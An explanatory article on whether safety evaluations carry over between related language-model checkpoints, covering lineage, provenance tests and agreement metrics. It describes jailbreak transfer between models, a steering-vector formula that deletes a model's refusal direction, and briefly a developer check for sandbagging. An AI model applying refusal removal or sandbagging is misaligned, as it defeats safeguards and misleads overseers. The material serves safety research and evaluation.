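# Using similarity between model checkpoints to pool or extrapolate safety results

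## What is claimed when a safety result is carried from one checkpoint to another

Developers and researchers usually test a safety measure on a few versions of a language model and then rely on it for others. They commonly justify this by arguing that the versions are similar because they came out of the same training, answer alike, or have matching internal workings. Whether that justification holds depends on what the similarity has to predict.

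A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its nodes, determine its output. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input.

Training sets a model's weights in two main stages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, through methods that include supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from a chosen set of examples, and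 reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, from the end of training or from somewhere along the way. *OLMo* (2024) describes an open model released with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 training steps. Training can also branch, so that one base model leads to several different models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of post-training that start from the OLMo 3 7B base model: "Think", for explicit reasoning, "Instruct", for conversation, and "RL-Zero", which applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. People casually call all of these "OLMo 3 7B", but a safety result on one of them describes only the checkpoint that was tested.

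Training also depends on random choices. A program generates them from a number called a seed, so a second run with the same seed can repeat them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the training examples. Two runs on the same data recipe (the same corpus, filtered and mixed in the same way) with different seeds therefore give two different base models. Even the same seed does not guarantee the same weights, because parallel computation on graphics chips is not perfectly repeatable.

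### Two interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change meant to make a model safer. The running examples are two kinds of intervention that act on refusal, which is when a model declines to do what a prompt asks.

Further safety training changes the weights. Chang and colleagues trained their base models for safety in a standard way. They first fine-tuned each model on a mixture that included public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), then applied direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one.

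The second example, a steering vector, leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is running. The usual recipe is short. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word), averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that separates requests the model tends to refuse from requests it tends to answer. Write r for that direction scaled to length 1 and x for the activations at some position in the text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two basic operations:

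- to induce refusal, replace x with x + αr, where the positive number α sets the strength;
- to remove refusal, replace x with x − (x·r)r, which deletes whatever part of x lies along r.

Subtracting the vector instead of adding it pushes the model toward compliance. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) subtracts it on jailbreak prompts to see whether the model stops refusing, and adds it on harmless instructions to see whether the model starts refusing. A single direction probably does not fully control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that successful steering with an added vector does not establish that one direction reliably controls the behaviour, and that earlier work found several independent directions for refusal. A steering vector can still have a measurable effect, which is what matters here.

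### The effect, and the claim about it

Let Y_m be some measured outcome for model m, for instance the percentage of harmful prompts it complies with. The effect of an intervention on that model is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it:

D_m = Y_m(with) − Y_m(without)

Both measurements have to use the same prompts, the same sampling settings and the same method of judging answers, or D_m will mix the intervention with a change of test. Now take two models, A and B, and some score s(A,B) for how similar they are. People who carry a safety result from A to B are relying on this:

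If s(A,B) is high, then |D_A − D_B| is small.

The claim concerns how the two models respond to a change, not how they behave before it. Suppose A and B both comply with 40% of harmful requests, and the same intervention lowers the rate to 10% for A and 30% for B. Then D_A is −30 points and D_B is −10 points, a gap of 20 points even though both models started at the same rate. Anyone who had tested the intervention only on A, and relied on the matching 40%, would have expected B to end near 10% and would have deployed a model that complies with harmful requests three times as often as that.

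The intervention could reduce compliance more in A than in B for ordinary reasons. A may have been close to refusing most of the requests it granted, so a small change was enough to make it refuse them, while B was not close to refusing the 40% it granted. A compliance rate doesn't show this difference because it counts only whether a model granted each request, not how close it was to refusing. The two models might also have granted quite different requests, and the intervention might work better on the kinds A granted.

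Three of the models Armstrong and colleagues tested each refused 89% of harmful prompts before any steering, but they responded differently to steering. For each model, the researchers built a separate refusal direction and added it at five strengths to find the lowest one that made the model refuse at least half of a set of harmless prompts. They expressed strength relative to the typical size of each model's activations, so that larger models would not need higher values just because of their size.

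| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts, no steering | Lowest strength that worked | Refusal of harmless prompts at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 89% | 0.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0.4 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 0.8 | 71% |

The required steering strength differs by a factor of eight. These models come from three different families, so the comparison provides little evidence about closely related models, and the baseline was measured on harmful prompts while the response was measured on harmless ones. But the comparison does show that a model's susceptibility to steering can't be inferred from its refusal rate.

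The opposite mismatch can also occur, where models start with different scores and finish with nearly equal ones. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains models to reason about when a safety intervention is due, applied the same procedure, data and settings to two sizes of Qwen3. On the paper's combined score, where higher is better, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 28.5 to 53.0 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 35.9 to 54.4. The trained models' scores differ by only 1.4 points, but their gains, 24.5 and 18.5, differ by 6. That 6-point difference may not matter for judging whether the trained 8B model is good enough, but it does matter for predicting the gain on a third model.

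Whether an intervention has the same effect on two models can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose an intervention reduces one model's compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 10%, and another's from 20% to 5%. The effects are −30 and −15 points, but both models lost three quarters of their harmful compliance. The second model could not have fallen by 30 points, because it started at 20%. Researchers should choose between points and proportions before they see the results.

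Every Y is also a noisy estimate. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated its jailbreak test with five random seeds for generating the answers, using 100 prompts each time, and found that the measured safety rate of the same model varied by up to 4.8 points (one standard deviation) between seeds. The quantity |D_A − D_B| is calculated from four such measurements. If each had an independent error of 4.8 points, the difference between the two effects would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points. A 20-point gap would then be about two standard deviations from zero, and a 5-point gap would be indistinguishable from chance. A small observed gap on a small test is therefore weak evidence that two models respond alike.

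### Pooling and extrapolation

Researchers use similarity between checkpoints either to pool safety results or to extrapolate them. Pooling combines results from several tested checkpoints into one estimate. Extrapolation uses results from tested checkpoints to predict the effect on an untested checkpoint.

Pooled results, unlike extrapolated ones, include data from every model they cover, but their average can be wrong for each model. In the 40/10/30 example, the pooled effect is −20 points, which is off by 10 points for both A and B. Such an average is useful only for describing a population of checkpoints that has been sampled sensibly. Developers pool results in their own safety work. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a check from Anthropic's system card for signs of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of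 two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a "helpful-only" snapshot, and had another model grade them. Researchers then read the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit case of sandbagging. This finding applies to the mixture. It supports a claim about the final model only to the extent that the other snapshots behave like it or that its share of the transcripts was large enough.

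Extrapolation uses no data from the model in question, so the conclusion depends entirely on that model's similarity to the one tested. This is also common practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the company tested the predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, against the danger thresholds in its safety framework and found that it reached none of them. The company's assessments showed no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model in the relevant areas, and it concluded from the older model's results that the newer one was also unlikely to reach the thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model in the same family. Its argument runs only from the more capable model to the less capable one. Flash is less capable than Pro, so if Pro stays below a capability threshold, Flash should too.

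These extrapolations concern a level, Y, rather than an effect, D, which makes them easier to defend. If two models perform alike across many capability tests, that is fairly direct evidence about how they will perform on another such test, but much less direct evidence about how each would respond to a steering vector or another round of safety training. The one-sided argument does not apply to effects at all, since a less capable model may respond to a safety intervention more strongly, less strongly or in some other way.

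### Carried and repeated interventions

"The same intervention" can also mean two things. A repeated intervention performs the same procedure again on B, for example by running the same safety training or building a new refusal vector from B's own activations. A carried intervention takes the finished product of work on A and applies it to B.

Carrying a result from one checkpoint to another usually requires some translation. *PRISM* (2026), which moves intervention directions from smaller models to larger siblings, explains that a direction cannot be copied directly because the two models' activation coordinates differ. Position 500 in one model's activations need not mean the same thing as position 500 in the other's. The method therefore feeds both models the same harmless inputs and learns a linear map W and an offset b such that the larger model's activations are approximately W times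 the smaller model's activations, plus b. It then uses the map to translate the direction.

Evidence for one kind of transfer is not evidence for the other. When a carried vector works in B, the two models have some corresponding machinery for refusal, at least in the directions that the map covers. This doesn't show how much B would gain from safety training, which works differently, by changing the weights. Success is also measured differently. Armstrong and colleagues report recovery, which is the effect of the carried vector on B divided by the effect of B's own vector on B. A recovery of 100% means that the translation lost nothing, but D_A and D_B could still be very different, because the ratio doesn't include A's effect and the researchers set the steering strength separately for each receiving model.

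When the intervention is repeated, D_A and D_B can be compared directly, as in the two StepSafe models. In that case, it is unknown whether any similarity measurable beforehand would have predicted the difference.

### Why people rely on similarity anyway

Researchers outside the developer often cannot test every checkpoint, which would be the obvious alternative to carrying a result over. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that developers who publish a model's weights generally publish only the final checkpoint, and that only fully open projects also release the data and intermediate stages. An outside researcher who wants ten closely related checkpoints may have to train them, which takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a set of 7-billion-parameter pretraining runs, small by current standards, that took about 15,000 hours each on an A100 graphics chip. Testing also requires many model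 outputs. Their study sampled 20 answers to each of 6,226 prompts, or roughly 125,000 answers per model and nearly 19 million for the 150 models in its main comparison.

Models also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind published the card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) in May 2026 and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, with versions 3.6 and 3.7 in between. The card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card for its evaluation approach and safety policies. Thoroughly testing an intervention can easily take longer than the time between two releases.

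A safety result may not carry over even between two systems with identical weights. In its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI treated safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computation per answer, and did not rerun the tests. By the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI still used the proxy in general but tested the Pro setting separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. The practice has drawn objections, and in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, one participant proposed an approximate check that outsiders could run by querying the ordinary model many times, letting a model pick the best response, and comparing the results with those of the ordinary model alone.

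People use three kinds of evidence to argue that two checkpoints are similar. Shared lineage is the training they have in common, which can range from the same data recipe to the same base model. Behavioural agreement is how often, or how closely, their outputs match on the same prompts. Representational similarity is how similarly their activations arrange the same inputs, which researchers often score from 0 to 1 using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

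## Establishing what training two checkpoints share

Shared lineage is often the easiest kind of similarity to claim, because a developer can point to training records without running either model. It comes in degrees. From the closest relationship to the most distant, two checkpoints may be:

- two post-trainings of one base model, for instance with the training examples in a different order;
- an earlier and a later checkpoint of one training run;
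- a fine-tuned model and the parent it started from;
- products of two runs with the same data recipe and the same seed;
- products of two runs with the same data recipe and different seeds;
- products of runs on different data recipes.

This order is only a rough guide to how alike the checkpoints will be. A base model and the chat model built on it are parent and child, yet only the chat model has learned to refuse. A fine-tune can also end up far from its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 that was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Small differences within one run can matter too. Lu and colleagues, whom Chang and colleagues cite, found that branches differing only in their last 1% of tokens refused differently after identical post-training.

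### What a shared base model adds

Chang and colleagues measured how informative several of these relationships are. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs that includes three runs for each of 25 data recipes. Within a recipe, the three runs differ only in their pretraining seed, and each produced a 1-billion-parameter base model from 100 billion tokens. The researchers gave all 75 base models the same safety training twice, with a different post-training seed each time, producing 150 models. The models answered 6,226 prompts, and the main comparison uses 3,212 of them, all harmful requests written to defeat refusal. The researchers used WildGuard, a language model that other developers also use for this purpose, to classify each response as a refusal or not.

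This gives each model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their profiles, corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the rates, so if one model's rate is 10 points higher than the other's on every prompt, their correlation is still 1.

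| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 |
| The data recipe and pretraining seed, but not the run | 0.844 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same base model fail on nearly the same prompts. Moving to a different run of the same recipe lowers the correlation between their failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by another 0.032. The first drop is 5.4 times as large as the second (95% interval 4.0 to 7.2). In all 25 recipes, models that shared a base model agreed most, followed by models that shared only the recipe, then models that shared neither. The correlation of 0.844 for a shared seed comes from reruns on a single recipe.

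Much of the agreement, even at the lowest figure of 0.779, has nothing to do with ancestry, because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the most effective prompts. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate how hard each request was to refuse and how effective each style of wording was, and subtract both. The gap in agreement between pairs that share a base model and pairs that share only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models with a common base model therefore agree on the particulars of individual prompts as well as on which prompts are generally hard.

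A collection of prompts that work on one model remains useful for testing a more distant relative, but the exact list of which prompts succeed does not carry over well. When one model complied with a prompt at least nine times in ten, a model with the same base model also met that threshold in 75.0% of cases, a model from another run of the same recipe in 60.9%, and a model from a different recipe in 58.7%. For the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, another run of the same recipe complied only about 7% less often, in relative terms, than the first model did.

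The run probably matters so much because the data don't determine a single set of weights. Many different sets predict text about equally well, and chance differences between runs determine which one each run reaches. The finished runs in this study had nearly the same average prediction error on unseen text. Chang and colleagues note earlier findings that runs differing only in their seed can have almost the same overall accuracy and still disagree on individual cases. Safety training then starts from whichever weights the run produced.

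### Which prompts fail, and how often

The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails. The researchers averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the prompts. Across the 150 models, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these averages, the base model within the recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%.

This fits with the correlations because the two calculations measure different features of the profile. If a recipe makes models comply slightly more often on almost every prompt, the average rises, but the prompts stay in nearly the same order, so the correlation hardly changes. If a model from a new run complies more on some prompts and less on others, the correlation falls, but the changes largely cancel in an average over thousands of prompts.

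The 49% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. The interval for the base model runs from 16% to 59%, so the data do not firmly establish whether the recipe or the base model matters more for the average. The differences the recipe explains are also small. The recipes' average rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, while a single model's rate typically lay 3.44 points from its own recipe's average.

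That makes it risky to compare two recipes using one model from each. Such comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe in 23.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With three base models per recipe and one post-training of each, the typical error falls from 3.44 points to 1.99. If one pair of models suggests that a data filtering method improves safety by 3 points, the gap may only reflect the difference between two runs.

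These figures describe the outcome after safety training, Y, not the effect of that training, D. They show that a shared recipe is a poor reason to expect two checkpoints to fail on the same prompts, but they don't show whether the size of an intervention's effect also depends on the training run.

### How far the result reaches

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies deploy. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models on one recipe, where the gap between sharing a base model and sharing a recipe was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap was present at every size but smallest in the 1-billion-parameter model, so these numbers are little help in predicting the gap in a model hundreds of times bigger.

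The models all come from one family of pretraining runs and one post-training method. When the researchers replaced the safety examples in one recipe with other public data, the gap was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original examples. The result therefore probably does not depend on one particular safety dataset, but the researchers did not try a different architecture or add reinforcement learning.

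Errors by the judge, WildGuard, are a more serious worry. In an audit of 383 responses, weighted to represent the full set, the researchers counted 30% as failures to refuse and WildGuard counted 55%. Nearly all of WildGuard's errors were refusals that it counted as failures. Such errors could inflate the main result, because two models with the same base model write nearly identical responses and WildGuard may make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's, both without the noise correction. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, because the interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

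*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a similar result for 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to give a higher number after a question mentions a high number. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data, using three seeds. The resulting patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. Changing the fine-tuning seed produced some variation, but less than changing the pretrained model did. OLMo and T5 come from separate runs and also differ in size and pretraining data, so the experiment supports the view that the base model matters but doesn't show whether the recipe or the run is responsible.

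### Why a matching configuration file does not prove a shared run

A configuration file lists the settings for a training run, such as the data, seed, learning rate and number of steps. Chang and colleagues tested whether two checkpoints with identical files can be treated as products of the same run. They pretrained one of their base models twice more from its original seed, using settings they reconstructed from DataDecide's code because DataDecide had released no file of them. They confirmed that the initial weights were identical to the original's in all 99 weight tensors (the arrays in which a model stores its weights), and that the reruns used the data order they had reconstructed for that seed.

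The runs still diverged from the first training step. In a short trial of three runs with the same settings, 93 to 96 of the 99 tensors differed after that step, by a few parts in a million. By step 100 the difference was about 2%. At the end of the full training, after 69,369 steps, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed. Graphics chips can cause this because they round the result of each addition and don't always add numbers in the same order. The researchers suspect one part of the attention calculation, but they did not isolate it.

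The separation also appears in behaviour. On this recipe, models with the same base model correlated at 0.985 and models from different seeds at 0.814. The same-seed reruns reached 0.844, closing only about 18% of the gap between those two figures. On harmless prompts, the reruns agreed slightly less (0.819) than runs with different seeds did (0.851). The researchers also trained one run that shared only its initial weights with the original and another that shared only its data order. Neither made a detectable difference. These reruns cover a single recipe and a single original seed, so other runs might separate more or less.

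Repeating only the post-training gave a very different result. The researchers post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the chips. The originals and repeats correlated at 0.9999, probably because post-training changes the shared base weights too little for small rounding differences to grow. A configuration mismatch can therefore be harmless, but two checkpoints with identical configurations may still come from separate pretraining runs.

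If two checkpoints were post-trained from exactly the same file of base model weights, they share the run that produced it. A developer can check this by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, provided that someone recorded them when each post-training began.

### Checking the records against the weights

People outside the developer often lack such records. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the field that names a model's base model is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models there document no parent.

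A careful developer's records can also mislead readers about which weights training started from. Before their main study, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce the post-training of OLMo 2 1B by its developer, Ai2, starting from the base weights named on the model card. Their model's profile correlated with Ai2's at 0.811, while two of their own post-trainings correlated at 0.933. The distance between the weights of their fine-tuned model and Ai2's was 4,955, compared with 42.6 between their own two models. This comparison revealed that Ai2 had started from a different branch in the same repository. When the researchers started from that branch, the correlation rose to 0.949.

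In that case the distances differed so much that nobody needed a formal test. In general, though, there is no natural threshold for how close two sets of weights must be to count as related. Zhu and colleagues address this by using the fact that the thousands of hidden units in each layer are numbered arbitrarily. Shuffling the units along with all their connections leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Unit 12 in one model therefore has no special relationship to unit 12 in a model that started from separate random weights, but if one model descends from the other, unit 12 is still recognisably the same unit in both.

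The test works as follows. Calculate how similar the weights of models A and B are. Then shuffle A's units at random T times, and count the number K of shuffled versions that are at least as similar to B as the original was. The p-value, the probability of a match this good if the models are unrelated, is

p = (1 + K) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in A with its closest match in B and tests whether the pairs follow the original numbering. It can produce far smaller p-values without any shuffling.

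The researchers applied the tests to 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs gave the lowest p-values the tests could produce, including those with Llemma, despite its long further training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different initial weights, up to 18 billion tokens. The faster tests gave this pair p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, correctly showing no sign of a relationship.

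Someone who wants to hide a model's origin could defeat these tests by shuffling its units. Zhu and colleagues developed another version that first matches the two models' units. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated pairs just as well in their experiments, and it works between models of different sizes. They used it to identify which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

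These tests have two important gaps for carrying over a safety result. They cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, and they detect a shared random starting point, which by definition makes a same-seed rerun related to the original. The final weights of two same-seed runs had a cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.110, against 0.0004 for runs with different seeds, so a sensitive test would probably report the pair as related. Yet agreement on which prompts fail is almost as low between models built on same-seed runs as between models from separate seeds.

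Newer methods try to identify how two models are related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) divides pairs of models into those with independent origins, those from the same model series and those with a shared base model. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) removes the structure that training creates in any network of the same type and compares what is left. On small networks and GPT-2 models, its score ranked every true descendant above every independent model and every distilled one. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's outputs without inheriting its weights, so it can behave much like that model without sharing any of its training run.

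The modelDNA tool is designed for quick checks. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, rather than the full 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, and compares the sample with a database of known models. It then gives a verdict with a probability, or no verdict at all. Comparing activations is a less reliable way to prove ancestry than comparing weights, because unrelated models may also score as highly similar (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*).

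### Identifying lineage from behaviour

Companies often provide access to a model without publishing its weights, so outsiders can study only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model derives from another by sending both the same short random prompts and counting how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so a match rate of, say, 20% means nothing alone. They therefore also measure how often the suspected descendant agrees with a set of unrelated models, and conclude that it derives from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more than with any of the unrelated models.

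In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parent-child pairs they identified were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true pairs. They warn that heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance and that models trained on similar data can look related when they are not. Zhu and colleagues saw the first problem with Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2 but whose output probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were.

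*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test of whether a model descends from a particular training run. Every training example influences the final model, but later examples partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones. Developers shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model's behaviour should not correlate with their order. If a model's behaviour does correlate with the order a run used, the model probably descends from that run. The tester has to know the order. A rerun with the same seed uses the same order as the original, so the test would probably have trouble distinguishing descendants of the two runs.

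In the models that Chang and colleagues tested, the profiles of failed refusals distinguish a shared recipe from a shared seed. Among models with a common base model, all pairs on the rerun recipe correlated at 0.96 or higher, while pairs that shared only the seed correlated at 0.87 or lower. The researchers also tested whether the profiles could identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from. They used one post-trained model from each run as a reference and matched the run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. They found the right run all 75 times, and 98% of the time on average when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. Matching models to their data recipe was much harder, and succeeded for 24 of 50 models with the full set of prompts.

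This makes 50 prompts an easy way to check a claim that two checkpoints share a base model, but only under similar conditions. Every model in the experiment had been through the same kind of post-training, and a different fine-tune might change the profile so much that it no longer matches. The correct run was also always among the 75 candidates. The method picks the closest reference even when none is a true relative, so an outsider who lacks a model from the right run will get a wrong answer unless they set a minimum correlation for accepting a match.

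## Measuring whether two checkpoints behave alike

Anyone who can send prompts to two models can measure their behavioural agreement without training records or weights. But it is easy to overestimate how similar the models are, because two models that refuse nearly all harmful prompts will agree on most of them even if they have nothing else in common.

Equal average scores are particularly weak evidence that two checkpoints behave alike. If each refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, they could fail on the same 100 prompts or on two sets of 100 with no prompt in common. If the sets don't overlap, a patch for one checkpoint's failures might do nothing for the other's. Researchers therefore have to compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt.

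### Collecting the responses

The prompts should be close to the behaviour the intervention targets. For a refusal vector, this means harmful requests and jailbreaks, which show where a model fails to refuse, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which show where it refuses too much. Close agreement on science questions is weak evidence of agreement on either kind of request. The prompts should also vary in difficulty, since a request that every model refuses raises the agreement of every pair without helping to distinguish the pairs.

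Chang and colleagues drew their prompts from seven public collections. Besides the jailbreaks in their main comparison, they included 1,240 plain harmful requests and 1,774 harmless ones. They removed any prompt that overlapped with their post-training data, because a model's response to a prompt it was trained on may not reflect how it responds to new ones.

Each model should answer each prompt several times. Language models usually sample each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so a model may refuse a borderline request once and grant it the next time. If the true refusal rate on a prompt is 50%, the rate measured from even 20 responses has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The sampling settings and the limit on response length should be the same for every model. Chang and colleagues discarded responses that failed an automatic check for repetition or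 for copying the prompt, since garbled text is not evidence that a model granted a request.

One judge then labels all the responses, but that judge may favor some checkpoints over others. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine language models marked other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose own answers resembled theirs, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

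Recognising a refusal takes less knowledge than marking an exam, so this bias may be smaller in safety tests. Checking the judge against human labels on both models is still worthwhile.

### Agreement beyond chance

Take the two models that each refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, with one response per prompt, and suppose their responses overlap like this:

| | B refuses | B complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
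| A refuses | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| A complies | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of prompts on which the models do the same thing, which here is (830 + 30) / 1,000, or 86%. That is only 4 percentage points more than chance would produce. If the models' failures were unrelated, B would still refuse 90% of the 900 prompts that A refused (810) and comply with 10% of the 100 that A complied with (10), so they would agree on 82% of the prompts.

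Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, expresses how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the models reach:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The failures lead to the same conclusion, since B shares only 30 of A's 100 failures, though chance would produce just 10.

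The same raw agreement can imply a very different overlap in failures at another refusal rate. If both models refused half the prompts and agreed on 86%, chance agreement would be 50%, kappa would be 0.72, and B would share 430 of A's 500 failures.

Error consistency uses the same formula but compares whether each model was right instead of which response it gave. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann developed it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people. They explain that when both are nearly always right, the few errors are the most informative trials.

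On harmful prompts alone, refusing is always right, so error consistency and Cohen's kappa are equal. They can differ greatly when harmless prompts are included. Suppose half the prompts are harmless, each model responds correctly to 90% of each half, and their errors are independent. The models agree on 82% of the prompts. Each refuses half of all prompts, so chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is 50% and kappa is 0.64. Error consistency is 0. The high kappa reflects only that both models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers should therefore use error consistency on a mixed set, or analyse the two kinds of prompt separately.

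Kappa's maximum possible value is also lower when the models' refusal rates differ. If model A complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and model B complies with the same 100 plus 200 more, B fails on every prompt that A fails on. But they agree on only 80% of the prompts, against 66% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.41. Reporting the number of shared failures alongside kappa makes the overlap clear. This number should be given as a fraction of each model's failures, which here is all of A's and a third of B's.

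The precision of all these figures depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts. If two models share 30 failures out of 100, the 95% interval is roughly 21% to 40%. With only 100 prompts, the same models would have about ten failures each and share about three, and the interval would be 7% to 65%.

Human labellers also disagree sometimes. The two researchers who labelled responses by hand for Chang and colleagues' study agreed with a kappa of 0.65 before they discussed their differences. Part of any measured disagreement between models may therefore come from unclear cases rather than from differences between the models.

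### Using probabilities instead of single answers

Goel and colleagues point out two weaknesses of error consistency. The measure counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. It also ignores confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, but their top answers differ.

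One proposed measure is chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement.

To calculate chance agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that models A and B give to the correct answer, and let n be the number of options. Then

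chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

The term ab is the chance that both checkpoints are right. The rest is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming each spreads its errors evenly over the n − 1 wrong options. If n varies between questions, the formula uses the average of 1/(n − 1). CAPA then combines observed and chance agreement as kappa does.

The paper illustrates the difference between error consistency and CAPA with two models answering two questions, each with two options. Model A gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and model B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct for one question and wrong for the other. Both models favour the first option each time, so they both get the same question right and the same question wrong, and error consistency is 1. The observed probabilistic agreement is 0.61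 and chance agreement is 0.505, so CAPA is only 0.21.

CAPA reduces to error consistency if each prompt has one label, refused or complied. With 20 responses per prompt, a researcher could instead use the measured refusal rates as CAPA's probabilities. This avoids treating a model that complies 11 times out of 20 as the opposite of one that complies 9 times.

Two identical models can also get a low score. Suppose A always refuses 800 of the 1,000 prompts and refuses each of the other 200 half the time. On average, it fails to refuse 100 prompts. If A answers the whole set again, it fails on about 100 prompts, but only about 50 of them are the same. The kappa between the two batches is about 0.44, and so is the CAPA between A and an exact copy of itself. If B shares 30 of A's 100 failures, it makes more sense to compare that 30 with the 50 that A would share with its own copy than with all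 100.

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA for multiple-choice questions and leave open how to compare free-text answers. Two models can comply with the same harmful request in quite different ways, and a label of "complied" doesn't distinguish a response with usable instructions from a vague one.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Correlating the two models' rates across prompts avoids turning each rate into a single label. But each rate comes from a limited number of responses, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation, so even two identical models would correlate below 1.

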